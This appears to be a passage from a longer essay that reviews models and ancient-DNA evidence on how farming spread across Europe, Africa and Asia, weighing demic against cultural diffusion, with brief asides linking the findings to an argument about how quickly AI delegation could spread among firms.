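In a second 1999 paper, *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, Fort and Méndez took the growth rate from two populations that had settled empty land. It was 0.032 a year, give or take 0.003, which more than doubles a population in a generation of 25 years. Records of Ethiopian shifting cultivators and Aboriginal Australians gave a mean squared distance of 1,544 km² per generation. For movement across a surface, *D* is a quarter of this figure divided by the generation time, or 1,544 / (4 × 25) = 15.4 km² a year. The speed is then

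2 × √(0.032 × 15.4) ≈ 1.4 km a year.

That is too fast, because people in the formula spread out continuously from birth, while real children live with their parents for years before settling elsewhere. To allow for the delay, Fort and Méndez divide the speed by 1 + *aT*/2, where *T* is the generation time. With *T* = 25 years the divisor is 1.4, and the predicted speed falls to 1.0 km a year.

The model matched the observed speed only after two corrections. The original version lacked the factor of a quarter and, with the inputs then in use, gave 2.86 km a year, nearly three times the observed speed. Including the factor lowers this to 1.43, and including the delay lowers it to 1.04. Both corrections are justified in their own right, and the match survived Fort and Méndez's further refinements to the mathematics, but both researchers already knew the speed they were trying to explain.

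The inputs are also uncertain. Some of the data on movement come from Aboriginal Australians, who were foragers, not farmers. In his 2025 review, Fort gets a similar speed from different numbers: a growth rate of 0.028 and children who settle 20 to 30 km from their parents, which makes *D* only 4 to 9. The simple formula, which ignores the delay, then gives 0.7 to 1.0 km a year. Including the delay would lower this to between 0.5 and 0.7, below the 0.9 to 1.3 that he accepts for Europe. More detailed calculations, using the recorded movements of five pre-industrial farming populations, give 0.68 to 1.48 (Fort 2015, *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*). Farmers' population growth and movement can therefore account for a speed of roughly this size, but the prediction is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

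### Speeds around the world

Fort's review brings together estimates for twelve large expansions of farming or herding.

| Expansion | Speed (km a year) |
|---|---|
| Near East to Europe | 0.9–1.3 |
| Iran to the Indus Valley | 0.6–1.3 |
| India (wheat and barley) | 1.7–1.9 |
| East Asia (rice) | 0.7–1.3 |
| Bantu farmers, eastward | 0.5–1.5 |
| Bantu farmers, southward | 1.3–2.5 |
| Khoekhoe herders, southwestern Africa | 1.2–3.6 |
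| Saladoid-Barrancoid, South America | 0.6–1.0 |
| Incised-Punctate, South America | 1.1–2.7 |
| Tupiguarani, South America | 1.5–1.9 |
| Una, South America | 0.7–0.9 |
| Japan (rice) | 1.6–2.5 |

Fort concludes that farming generally spread at about 1 km a year. This is right as an order of magnitude, which is remarkable given how different the crops and climates were. But only five of the twelve speed ranges include 1.0 km a year. Six lie entirely above it, and the Una range lies just below.

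Some of the faster expansions crossed land where people already farmed. The Incised-Punctate farmers moved through the territory of other farmers, and parts of India had their own millets, pulses and cattle before wheat and barley arrived. The Saladoid-Barrancoid and Una farmers, who moved mostly through forager country, were slower, perhaps because a farmer can add a crop more easily than a forager can change a whole way of life. But Bantu farmers and Khoekhoe herders moved south quickly through forager country. Researchers have suggested that many foragers joined the Khoekhoe expansion because herding is easier to learn than farming. A preference for moving onward rather than back could also explain the speed of both expansions, without any foragers learning to farm or herd.

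### Fast coasts and a slow interior

Along the western Mediterranean, farming spread at 7.5 to 10.6 km a year, covering some 3,200 km of coast in little more than four centuries. This became clear only after the archaeologist João Zilhão set aside unreliable dates, such as those from the charcoal of old trees, whose inner rings can be centuries older than the fire. Fort's model reproduces this speed only if farmers moved about 300 km per generation, compared with about 50 km inland. This is plausible by boat, since reconstructed Polynesian vessels could cover 300 km in a day or two. But Fort infers the distance from the speed, so the model's match to the speed does not count as a successful prediction. Farming also did not always spread quickly by sea. By one estimate, it took about 2,300 years to get from Cyprus to southern Italy, only 1,500 km away.

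Inland, the farming front slowed from about 1.6 km a year in the Balkans almost to a standstill in northern Germany. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* (Isern, Fort and Vander Linden, 2012) attributes this to the dense forager populations of the north, which left farmers less room. In the simplest model of competition for space, the front moves at full speed where there are no foragers and stops where they are most numerous.

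Fort's review points out that this model has no adjustable parameters, and that no climate model has reproduced the slowdown even with adjustable parameters. But because the model measures forager density relative to its highest value along the route, it has to predict a stop at the northern end, whether many foragers lived there or only somewhat more than elsewhere. The real test is how the speed declines along the way, which the model fits reasonably well.

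If competition for space is the right explanation, large numbers of foragers could delay the spread of farmers for centuries. This would count against the delegation argument's premise that groups which hold out cannot protect themselves, at least for that long.

### The cultural effect

Fort uses the front speed to estimate how much learning contributed. The cultural effect is the percentage of the speed that is due to foragers learning to farm:

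cultural effect = 100 × (*s* − *s*₀) / *s*,

where *s* is the actual speed and *s*₀ is the speed that farmers would have reached if no forager had joined them. If farming advanced at 1.0 km a year and farmers alone would have managed 0.8, the cultural effect is 20 percent.

For Europe, Fort calculates *s*₀ from the movements of the Issongos, a farming people of central Africa, and gets between 0.68 and 0.92 km a year. Combining the lowest of these with the highest observed speed, 1.3 km a year, gives a cultural effect of 48 percent. The lower limit is zero, because 0.92 is within the range of observed speeds. In 2012, Fort's *Synthesis between demic and cultural diffusion in the Neolithic transition in Europe* had put the effect at about 40 percent. The range of zero to 48 percent better reflects what can be inferred from the speed alone.

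The same method puts the cultural share of the speed at 0 to 42 percent for rice in eastern Asia, 0 to 37 percent for the eastward Bantu expansion and 8 to 47 percent for the southward one. Since nearly all the upper limits are below 50 percent, Fort concludes that most farming expansions were mainly demic. This assumes that early farming populations grew and moved much like the recent ones whose data the method uses. If Europe's first farmers would have spread only 0.5 km a year through their own population growth and movement, the upper limit there would be 62 percent.

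In the Khoekhoe case, the conclusion depends on the margin of error. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* (2014) based the conclusion in its title on a speed of 1.4 to 3.3 km a year. With a wider margin of error, Fort now puts the speed at 1.2 to 3.6 km a year and the cultural effect at 3 to 68 percent, so either process could have been the main one.

Slow fronts are even harder to interpret. Fort (2015) calculated that if farming spread only by learning, and converts stayed where they were, it would advance 0.03 to 0.66 km a year. Northern Europe, the Alps and the land west of the Black Sea fell in that range, and he attributed the spread there to learning. In *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018) then measured Scandinavia at 0.44 to 0.66 km a year, also within that range. But they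 estimated the population growth rate from Scandinavian sites instead of borrowing it from recent peoples, and Fort's review now gives a cultural effect there of at most 42 percent. A slow front could therefore reflect foragers learning to farm, farmers multiplying slowly, or perhaps competition for space.

### Why a matching speed does not exclude learning

In the simplest model that includes learning, the speed becomes 2√((*a* + *C*/*T*)*D*), where *C* is the learning rate, the number of foragers each farmer converts per generation. With the worked example's growth rate and generation time, learning changes the speed as follows.

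| Foragers converted per farmer per generation | Increase in speed |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 50% |

If one farmer in ten converted a forager in each generation, the front would advance at 1.06 km a year instead of 1.0. This difference is too small to detect with radiocarbon dates, since estimates for Europe alone range from 0.9 to 1.3. Uncertainty about farmers' growth rates matters more, because the predicted speed changes by about 20 percent between the lowest and highest rates that Fort considers realistic, 0.023 and 0.033. In a conference talk, *The Neolithic spread in Europe*, Fort (2025) calculated that the speed is compatible with 0 to 40 percent of early farmers having married or converted a forager. This share of farmers is a different quantity from the cultural effect. Ancient DNA narrows the share to between 1 and 8 percent, and simulations by LaPolice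 and colleagues also point to limited learning.

A large share of foragers can take up farming even if the learning rate is low. The speed of the spread depends on the outer edge of the front, where a few farmers live among many foragers. In the model from Fort's talk, a learning rate of 0.1 means that once farmers far outnumber foragers, about a tenth of the remaining foragers take up farming in each generation. If the others survived and only replaced themselves, about 65 percent of the foragers would have switched after ten generations. Nearly all of them would switch after the front had passed, and the front would move only 6 percent faster than if nobody had ever switched.

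A constant speed does not prove migration either. Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues, in *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, point out that almost the same equations describe the movement of people and of ideas, because both spread through many small random events. In 2005, Pinhasi and colleagues treated the failure of learning models to produce the right speed as evidence for demic diffusion. Fort's later learning-only model was also too slow for most of Europe, but in that model converts and their children did not move. If they moved as other farmers did, they would carry farming forward too.

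*Cultural and Demic Diffusion of First Farmers, Herders, and their Innovations* (Lemmen, 2015) simulated the spread of farming across 294 regions of Eurasia and North Africa with movement only, learning only, and both. Lemmen tuned each version to the dates when farming reached Europe. The mixed version fitted best, and in 90 percent of the regions neither process dominated over the whole period. The mixed version may have fitted best simply because it was more flexible, and the regions, averaging about the size of Italy, are too large to reproduce local encounters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that arrival dates alone can establish which process was mainly responsible.

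The speed is even less informative about whether foragers were compelled. The basic formula does not include foragers, so it gives the same speed whether farmers drove them out, settled land they had little use for, or found nobody there.

A practice can spread much faster when adults learn it easily from one another. Pottery, for example, spread among foragers in eastern Europe at 6 to 10 km a year, faster than any inland advance of farming in Fort's review. Cavalli-Sforza's explanation for farming's slower spread was that it takes years to learn and changes a person's whole way of life, so it passes mainly from parents to children and has to wait for the children to grow up. A firm that can copy a rival's AI system within months doesn't have to wait that long, so farming's speed of a kilometre a year is a poor guide to how quickly delegation could spread.

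## What ancient DNA shows about replacement

Ancient DNA shows that the people who farmed most of Europe after the transition descended mainly from newcomers. Olalde and colleagues estimate that newcomers supplied 70 to 100 percent of a region's ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BCE.

Forager ancestry was lowest at the start of farming and later recovered. Aoki (2024) reports in *Interpreting the demic diffusion of early farming in Europe* that it rarely exceeded 10 percent among early farmers. In Poland and Romania, 16 of 30 people from the farming period had significantly more local forager ancestry than an early farmer from Germany. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* puts their forager share at 9 to 20 percent in Romania and 9 to 97 percent in Poland. Excluding three extreme cases, the share rose by about five percentage points per thousand years.

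Individuals could be very far from these averages. *Interactions between earliest Linearbandkeramik farmters and central European hunter gatherers* (Nikitin, Stadler and colleagues, 2019) describes three men from Brunn, near Vienna, one of the oldest farming settlements in central Europe. Forager ancestry made up less than 1 percent of one man's genome, about 12 percent of another's and about 57 percent of the third's. All three ate like farmers. The man with the most forager ancestry had grown up elsewhere, and his grave held six small stone tools made of rock from Hungary, some 200 km away. People of forager descent were therefore living as farmers within a few generations of farming's arrival.

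Newcomers later replaced farmers too. After 2500 BCE, people who used Bell Beaker pottery crossed to Britain and replaced 90 to 100 percent of the local farmers' ancestry. Both populations farmed, so a large turnover in ancestry does not by itself show that the newcomers had a better way of getting food.

### How geneticists estimate a mixture

Suppose 80 percent of early farmers' copies of a gene carry a certain variant, compared with 20 percent of foragers' copies. If 65 percent of a later population's copies carry it, a simple mixture of the two groups would be three-quarters farmer and one-quarter forager, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. One variant is poor evidence because its frequency can drift by chance, so geneticists combine hundreds of thousands of variants and test whether the best mixture fits the data well enough.

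The test can reject a proposed mixture. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* covers 657 people in 94 groups from 16 regions of Europe. A mixture of Anatolian farmers and western European foragers fitted about 80 percent of the groups. Some others needed a different forager source, and five groups fitted none of the mixtures the researchers tried. Anatolian farmers contributed about 40 to 98 percent of the ancestry. This range is wider than the usual 70 to 100 percent because some regions kept much more forager ancestry.

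The sources are also stand-ins for the real ancestors. LaPolice and colleagues used 21 early farmers from the Balkans and the Aegean to represent farmers in general, and 18 foragers to represent the people that farmers met. Because the 21 farmers already had a little forager ancestry, the estimates of forager ancestry for a few people fell slightly below zero percent, and the team excluded those people. Using 26 Anatolian farmers instead gave similar results.

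### How rarely foragers joined

Because an ancestry share results from centuries of births, deaths and moves, LaPolice and colleagues used simulations to find out how often foragers joined the farmers. They simulated the spread with different rates of joining and compared the results with real genomes. They estimated ancestry for 1,531 people and kept 618 who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago, had precise estimates, and had almost no ancestry from the later migrations out of the steppe. In this group, farmer ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from a starting point near Ankara.

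Each simulated person has an age, a location, a livelihood and a pair of chromosomes with markers for farmer ancestry. Every year, people move a short random distance, may have a child with someone within 10 km, and may die. Foragers may also become farmers, with a probability equal to the learning rate multiplied by the farmers' share of the people within 10 km. With *F* farmers and *H* foragers nearby and a learning rate *f*, the expected number of conversions a year is

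*f* × *H* × *F* / (*F* + *H*).

This is close to *f* × *F* at the outer edge of the front, where farmers are few, and close to *f* × *H* behind the front, where nearly everyone farms.

The conversion rate that best matched the genomes was about 0.001 a year. At this rate, about one farmer in 1,000 at the edge of the front converted a forager each year, or about 2.5 percent of farmers per generation. This much learning accounts for only about 0.5 percent of the front's speed, or about five metres a year on a front advancing one kilometre a year.

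Intermarriage could explain the same ancestry without any learning. LaPolice and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, let some people choose partners regardless of livelihood, and counted the children of mixed couples as farmers. The model best matched the ancestry data when about 98 percent of mating was within groups. The estimates for learning and intermarriage each attribute all the forager ancestry to one cause, so if foragers both learned farming and married farmers, both were rarer than estimated.

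The team repeated the estimate under other assumptions.

| Version of the simulation | Learning rate per year |
|---|---|
| Plain square landscape | 0.0008 |
| Map of Europe | 0.0010 |
| Map, with different death rates by age | 0.0007 |
| Map, with more movement east and west | 0.0011 |
| Map, with mountain barriers and slightly faster coasts | 0.0009 |
| Map, with much faster movement along the Mediterranean, Danube and Rhine | 0.0010 |
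| Southern Europe only | 0.0012 |
| Northern Europe only | 0.0009 |
| Genomes more than 6,500 years old | 0.0007 |
| Genomes 5,500 to 6,500 years old | 0.0011 |
| Genomes less than 5,500 years old | 0.0013 |

LaPolice and colleagues consider the estimate of 0.0007 from the oldest genomes the most representative of the expansion itself, because later people also had ancestry from foragers who joined after the front had passed. The estimate barely changed when they calculated ancestry from 53 markers that clearly separate farmers from foragers. When they let the children of mixed couples in their model take up either parent's livelihood, farmer ancestry showed a similar decline with distance.

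The margins of error on the individual estimates are too small, and the order of magnitude is much more reliable than the second digit. For the map of Europe, the 95 percent interval is 0.00100 to 0.00102, but changing only the death rates moves the estimate to 0.0007. The calculation also assumes that only measurement error makes a person's ancestry differ from the average at that distance, and the men from Brunn show that this is unrealistic.

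The simulation also assumes that competition kills off the foragers. Land supports 1.28 farmers per square kilometre but only 0.064 foragers, and each person's risk of death rises in proportion to how far the local population exceeds what that person's way of life can support. A forager surrounded by farmers at full density therefore faces about twenty times the normal risk, and unconverted foragers soon die out. The simulation's match with real genomes shows how many foragers must have joined the farmers if competition killed the rest, but it is not evidence that competition did so. In some regions, foragers and farmers actually lived near each other for centuries.

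Other simplifications probably matter less. Farmers in the main model never go back to foraging, although some real communities may have. The modelled distances that people move follow a bell curve, unlike those recorded for recent farming peoples. Nobody has measured how far Neolithic people moved in a lifetime.

### Other models of the same spread

In *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017) made an earlier estimate from a single genetic marker, using mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, from 513 Neolithic people. Haplogroup K, a family of related maternal lines, was common among early farmers in Syria and almost absent among European foragers. It became rarer among farmers with distance from Syria, whereas it would have stayed about equally common everywhere if farmers had spread without mixing. The decline fitted simulations in which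 2 percent of pioneer farmers in each generation, give or take 1 percentage point, had children with a forager or taught one to farm.

The simulations also reproduced an unusually low frequency of K in Sweden, even though northeastern Spain, where K was more common, is farther from Syria. Farmers moved more slowly inland than along the Mediterranean, so they took more generations to reach Sweden, which left more time for mixing. The method assumes that K did not become rarer by chance or through natural selection, and some regional samples contain only about ten people.

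Isern and colleagues argued that genome-wide ancestry shares could not be used to work out how many farmers took part in cultural diffusion. Early farmers in Germany had 7 percent forager ancestry, for example, but that does not mean 7 percent of farmers mixed with foragers, and no theory then linked the two numbers. LaPolice and colleagues later linked them by simulating whole chromosomes, and their estimate of 2.5 percent per generation is close to the earlier result. This agreement between two kinds of genetic data is good evidence that mixing was rare, although both models assume the same twentyfold difference in density.

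Tsoupas and colleagues, a team led from the University of Geneva, allowed the rate of mixing to change over time. They simulated the spread of farming along the Danube and compared the results with high-quality DNA from 16 foragers and 51 farmers. Their map consists of cells 100 km across, each able to hold a forager population and a farmer population. For every run, they checked whether the simulated foragers and farmers lived at the places and times of the real skeletons. About 96 percent of the runs failed this check.

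In the best of six scenarios, which had a probability of 0.77, mixing started at zero when farmers reached a cell and then rose to 2 or 3 percent of contacts per generation, although anything from 0.2 to almost 10 percent would fit. The central estimate for the length of this increase is about 1,750 years, but the plausible range is 50 to 3,400. An increase over only 50 years would be hard to distinguish from a constant rate, and this scenario was also the most flexible of the six. When the researchers left it out, the best remaining scenario also had mixing increase over time, but with a probability of only 0.43.

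Silva, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece*, had already found increasing mixing along the Danube using maternal DNA alone. Their finding is only partly independent support, because some of the same researchers used an earlier version of the same program. Still, increasing mixing would explain why forager ancestry recovered after a low start.

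The Geneva and LaPolice models differ greatly on competition. To keep foragers alive long enough to match the skeletons, Tsoupas and colleagues had to assume weak competition along the northern part of the route, as if the two populations shared only about a fifth of their resources. They suggest that the first farmers may have settled land that foragers did not occupy. Foragers and farmers could then have lived side by side for a long time and rarely had children together. Mixing is rare in both models, but they imply different fates for the foragers.

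Aoki used equations rather than simulated individuals, and tracked three populations: Anatolian farmers, foragers, and foragers who had converted to farming. He asked when all three could coexist behind the front. Let *p*ᶠ and *p*ᶜ measure how strongly foragers hold back the growth of Anatolian farmers and of converts, and let *σ* measure conversion relative to population growth. Stable coexistence requires, among other things,

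*p*ᶜ > *p*ᶠ + *σ*,

so foragers must compete harder against converts than against Anatolian farmers. Without this extra competition, a steady supply of converts would eventually swamp the original farmers. The converts' share of the farming population settles at *σ* / (*p*ᶜ − *p*ᶠ). Aoki's example, with 0.01 / (0.5 − 0.4), gives 10 percent, but he chose those values to illustrate the result and did not estimate them from DNA.

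Aoki suggests that converts may have kept hunting on their ancestral land and clashed with the foragers who still lived off it. But the requirement may come from the model's assumption that the descendants of converts and of Anatolian farmers stay permanently separate, when real families would have merged within a few generations. The model also predicts that people of European forager descent would eventually have invaded Anatolia, which Aoki acknowledges the evidence does not support.

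### Migration without replacement

Farming can spread mainly because farmers multiply and move, and still leave local ancestry largely intact. In simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, at learning rates from about 0.005 to 0.1 a year (five to a hundred times the European estimate), most of the front's speed still comes from farmers' growth and movement, but their ancestry becomes rare except near the origin.

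This happens because dilution compounds. Suppose that pioneers advance in steps, and at each step 5 percent of the founders of the next settlements are newly recruited foragers. After *n* steps, the original farmers' share of the ancestry is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60 percent after 10 steps, 49 percent after 14 and 36 percent after 20. The recruits increase the speed of each step only slightly, and that gain does not compound. Tsoupas and colleagues cite more realistic simulations in which 5 percent mixing at each stage also left about 50 percent forager ancestry.

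Farmers therefore replaced foragers in Europe only because foragers very rarely joined them. Once the learning rate exceeds 0.003 a year, or about one farmer in 330 converting a forager each year, more than half of the later farmers' ancestry comes from foragers across most of the simulated square.

Geneticists often take unchanged ancestry as a sign that a practice spread through learning. Ancestry changed little when farming spread within southwest Asia and when Bell Beaker pottery first spread between Iberia and central Europe. LaPolice and colleagues point out that both could still have been mainly demic, meaning that the people who moved brought the practice with them. Unchanged ancestry is therefore not enough to tell how a practice spread, and other evidence is needed. In western Anatolia, for example, Koptekin and Somel (2025) conclude that farming practices first arrived through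 cultural contact, and that movement and mixing came later.

This uncertainty is about what drove the spread of farming, not about who farmed afterwards. If most of a region's farmers descended from its foragers, newcomers did not replace the local population, no matter how much they sped up the spread.

### Ancestry share and adoption share

Forager ancestry can end up below 5 percent even if every forager takes up farming, but the share depends heavily on when they switch. The table shows simple arithmetic for a hypothetical valley that can feed 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers, again a twentyfold difference. It assumes that everyone in the farming community has the same number of surviving children, and that foragers who don't join leave no descendants in the valley.

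| What happens in the valley | Adoption share | Forager ancestry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 farmers fill the valley, then all 100 foragers join | 100% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 farmers fill the valley, then 50 foragers join | 50% | 2.4% |
| 100 farmers arrive, all 100 foragers join at once, and the population grows to fill the valley | 100% | 50% |
| 100 farmers arrive, 10 foragers join at once, and the population grows to fill the valley | 10% | 9.1% |

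Ten foragers who join at the start leave almost twice as much ancestry as a hundred who join once the valley is full. Most early farmers had 10 percent forager ancestry or less, which could therefore mean either that nearly all the foragers joined late or that a few joined early.

The 4.8 percent also depends on the assumed population densities. It would be 6.3 percent if farmers lived only 15 times as densely as foragers, as in Aoki's example, and 2 percent with the fiftyfold difference that Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza assumed in the 1970s.

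Foragers who convert to farming leave less ancestry if they raise fewer children. In Aoki's model, converts make up 10 percent of the farmers at the front when their population grows as fast as that of the Anatolian farmers. Their share drops to about 3 percent if the Anatolian population grows one and a half times as fast as theirs, and rises to about 22 percent if it grows a tenth more slowly. A low share of forager ancestry could therefore mean that few foragers converted, or that those who did were poor and lost more of their children.

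The later recovery of forager ancestry is harder to explain by late joining alone. If farmers lived at twenty times the density of foragers, the last foragers in a full valley could raise the share of forager ancestry by no more than about five percentage points, but the rise was larger in some places. Foragers may have been more numerous there, or farmers fewer. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that a collapse in central Europe's farming population around 5000 BCE contributed. People with more forager ancestry may also have moved in from elsewhere.

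Even at the low learning rate estimated from ancient DNA, a large share of foragers could have adopted farming if foragers survived among farmers for long enough. At a rate of 0.001 a year, about 22 percent of an otherwise stable forager population would convert in 250 years, and about 63 percent in 1,000 years. If the foragers who had not converted died out within a generation, as they could under the strong competition in the LaPolice model, only 2 or 3 percent would convert.

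### The Bantu and Austronesian expansions

LaPolice and colleagues note that farming expansions outside Europe varied considerably in how far they replaced forager ancestry. Replacement varied even within the Bantu expansion, which carried farming and Bantu languages from west-central Africa across much of the continent's south and east. In Malawi, the foragers of a few thousand years ago left almost no detectable ancestry in the people living there today. Farther south, some Bantu-speaking peoples have substantial ancestry from the foragers and herders who lived there before them, including roughly a fifth of the ancestry of the Tswana.

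The Austronesian expansion took farmers by sea from Taiwan through the islands of Southeast Asia and into the Pacific. Vanuatu and Tonga were uninhabited when they arrived about 3,000 years ago, so the first settlers' almost wholly East Asian ancestry does not mean that they had displaced anyone. People of Papuan ancestry moved to Vanuatu later, and most of the ancestry there is now Papuan, yet the islanders still speak Austronesian languages. Ancestry can thus change greatly while language persists, and someone with only modern DNA might wrongly conclude that local foragers had adopted the settlers' way of life.

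### Motive, pressure and consent

DNA shows who had surviving children with whom, but not why. LaPolice and colleagues mention competition for resources, social hierarchy and economic dependence as possible pressures on foragers to farm, but their learning rate does not distinguish foragers who farmed under such pressures from those who chose to freely. In the Geneva model, a forager who takes up farming, a forager absorbed by farmers and a child of mixed parents all count as the same flow of genes.

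The 98 percent rate of within-group mating is equally hard to interpret. Farmers may have refused forager partners, or foragers may have avoided farmers. Or the two groups may have lived on different land and seldom met, in which case the rate is weak evidence of what either group thought of the other.

A falling share of ancestry also doesn't show that the number of foragers fell, just as a firm's share of a growing industry can fall without the firm shrinking. Where forager numbers did fall, the genetic result could be the same whether people were killed, caught new diseases, had fewer children or moved away. Archaeologists have to look for the causes in bones, settlements and the remains of food.

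The simulations support long coexistence with some mixing, but violence is not one of their variables, so a forager population that shrank because of raids would look the same in them as one that shrank because of hunger. They therefore cannot test the claim about violence in Alexandros Tsoupas's statement, quoted by Schreiber (2025) in *Agriculture spread via coexistence and gradual mixing*, that the transition "was not characterized by violent confrontation or complete replacement". The Geneva paper itself mentions massacre sites and mass graves in central Europe from around 5000 BCE, during the period when, by its account, mixing increased.

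## Where local foragers took up farming, delayed it or gave it up

Away from the main path of farming through Europe, farmers often replaced foragers only partly, and in some regions hardly at all. Some foragers adopted farming in whole or in part, while others lived near farmers for centuries and kept fishing. These cases are the best evidence of how much choice foragers had, because people who went without farming for a thousand years must have had a workable alternative.

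### Where farming began

The first farmers of the Fertile Crescent were not closely related to one another, as they would have been if a single people had invented farming and then spread across the region. *Early Neolithic genomes from the eastern Fertile Crescent* (Broushaki, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports the genomes of four people from the Zagros Mountains of Iran, three of whom lived about 10,000 years ago. Their ancestors had separated from those of Anatolia's early farmers some 46,000 to 77,000 years ago, long before anybody grew crops. The fourth, a man from Wezmeh Cave, came from a place with no clear trace of a farming settlement, but the chemistry of his bones fits a diet rich in cultivated cereals. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran* describes a woman from a goat-herding community in the same mountains who was also genetically distinct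 from Anatolian farmers and most similar to foragers of the Caucasus.

Feldman and colleagues note that the population of the southern Levant also stayed much the same as it took up farming. Several separate forager populations therefore became farmers. They may still have learned from one another, since people can exchange seeds and goats without mixing genetically.

Farming reached central Anatolia from the Fertile Crescent slightly later, by about 8300 BCE. Feldman and colleagues estimate that the farmers of Boncuklu had about 90 percent local forager ancestry. Some two thousand years later, Anatolian farmers still got about 79 percent of their ancestry from people like those of Boncuklu, and the rest from the Levant. A newer analysis puts the local share at Boncuklu and neighbouring Aşıklı at only about 65 percent. It uses early farmers from Upper Mesopotamia, the land around the upper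 Tigris and Euphrates, to represent the newcomers, whereas Feldman and colleagues used early farmers from Iran. Both estimates rely on one skeleton, from Pınarbaşı, to represent all the region's earlier foragers. Even so, locals were the main ancestors of central Anatolia's farmers by both estimates, so people there mostly imitated their neighbours rather than being replaced by them.

### West Anatolia

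Settled villages existed in central Anatolia for nearly two thousand years before they became common in the west, although no great natural barrier separates the two regions. Dilek Koptekin and colleagues (2025) investigated this delay in *Out-of-Anatolia*, the source of the 65 percent estimate, using 30 new genomes from people who lived between 7800 and 6000 BCE.

The oldest of these genomes comes from someone who lived at Girmeler, in southwestern Anatolia, around 7700 BCE. People there had hearths, a lime-plastered floor, sickle blades and wheat, and they buried their dead in a flexed position, as villagers in central Anatolia did. But the Girmeler genome closely resembles that of the Pınarbaşı forager, who lived more than five thousand years earlier, and has no detectable ancestry from farther east. The simplest explanation is that local people had copied some of their neighbours' practices.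 The genetic evidence for this comes from a single person, and less than 1 percent of the DNA surviving in the remains was human.

Full farming villages spread through west Anatolia from about 7000 BCE, this time with migrants. In most of the villages that Koptekin and colleagues could model, 28 to 53 percent of the ancestry was local and the rest came from the east. The proportions varied even within a village. One person who lived at Aktopraklık, in the northwest, around 6600 BCE still had an entirely local genetic profile, but nobody in the sample did after about 6500 BCE. The last unmixed foragers may have married into the villages within a few centuries, or kept apart and died out. Every later genome comes from a farming settlement, so foragers who kept apart would be missing from the sample.

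Farmers who crossed from Anatolia to Greece seem to have mixed very little with local foragers. Koptekin and colleagues found no additional forager ancestry there, although their tests could have missed a contribution of less than about 10 percent. Nobody has yet sequenced the genome of a forager from Greece, so the team used foragers from the Balkans and west Anatolia as stand-ins.

The team then asked whether villages with similar customs also had similar ancestry. It recorded which of 58 elements of material culture were present at each site, and measured the cultural distance between two sites as the fraction of their combined elements that only one of them had. If two villages had 20 elements between them and shared 12, the distance would be 8/20, or 0.4. Across the 16 sites with genetic data, cultural and genetic distance both rose with geographic distance (correlations of 0.49 and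 0.58). They were weakly correlated with each other (0.26), but this link disappeared once the team allowed for geography, so neighbouring villages resembled each other in customs whether or not their people were related.

Koptekin and colleagues infer that ideas mixed faster than people did. This is convincing for what they counted, including burials, buildings, pottery, stone tools and sources of obsidian, the volcanic glass used for blades. Their data are weaker evidence about farming, which takes far longer to learn than a pottery style. They also had only 16 sites, and combined several centuries of occupation at each, so they could easily have missed a modest link between ancestry and culture.

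In *When ideas travel further than people*, an announcement from METU, the Turkish university that co-led the research, Koptekin says, "We don't need crises or big migration events to bring about change." Girmeler fits this well. Its people settled down and used cereals some seven centuries before farming villages became common in the region, so they can hardly have done it because farmers were taking their land. They could still have been short of game or had a run of bad winters, which neither a genome nor a plaster floor would show. The change at Girmeler was also only partial. By the time west Anatolia had full-scale farming, it also had many newcomers, and the locals who joined them may have had fewer options.

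### The wetlands of the Lower Rhine and Meuse

In the river deltas and along the coasts of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, populations with about half forager ancestry lasted some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. Olalde and colleagues found this in the genomes of 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BCE.

Farmers settled the loess soils to the south around 5500 BCE, but the earliest person in the sample with any farmer ancestry lived more than a thousand years later. She was buried at Nieuwegein in the central Netherlands around 4250 BCE. She belonged to the Swifterbant culture, whose people lived on dunes and river levees among peat bogs and farmed only on the side. Forager ancestry varied widely within Swifterbant communities. A mother and daughter from Nieuwegein had only forager ancestry, while the forager share was 84 percent in another person,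 60 to 63 percent in three others, and 37 to 45 percent in four. Over the next 1,500 years or so, the forager share in the wider region settled at about 40 to 50 percent.

The region's male lines came from foragers and its maternal lines mostly from farmers, which suggests that farmer ancestry came mainly through women. The X chromosome supports this. A mother passes an X chromosome to every child, while a father passes one only to his daughters. If farmer women have children with forager men, farmers supply half of the children's non-sex chromosomes but two-thirds of their X chromosomes. Olalde and colleagues found significantly more farmer ancestry on the X chromosome than on the non-sex chromosomes. They think the women probably also brought knowledge of farming.

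According to Olalde and colleagues, these communities did not fully take up farming because their land did not suit the kind of farming practised on the loess and provided plenty of fish, game and wild plants. It also helped that the farmers kept to the fertile loess and the wetland people to their waterways, so for a long time neither group needed the other's land. People could still move between the two areas. Three people at Tiel, on the Dutch rivers, had only about 20 percent forager ancestry around 3700 BCE, and their pottery and stone tools resembled those of farmers to the southeast, so they or their recent ancestors had probably moved in from there.

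The sample of 112 people is uneven. Forty come from a single site in western Germany and 18 from caves in the Ardennes. Only 19 come from Dutch communities between the arrival of farming and about 2500 BCE. The persistence of forager ancestry across the region is well established, but the Dutch wetlands have few or no genomes for long periods.

Around 3000 BCE the wetland people began to farm more intensively and to use the ard, a simple plough. Soon afterwards they also took up the pottery of the Corded Ware culture, which migrants with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea had spread through much of Europe. Again, the locals adopted a foreign practice with few foreigners among them. Of three people from Dutch settlements with this pottery, one had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12 to 16 percent of their ancestry from Corded Ware people.

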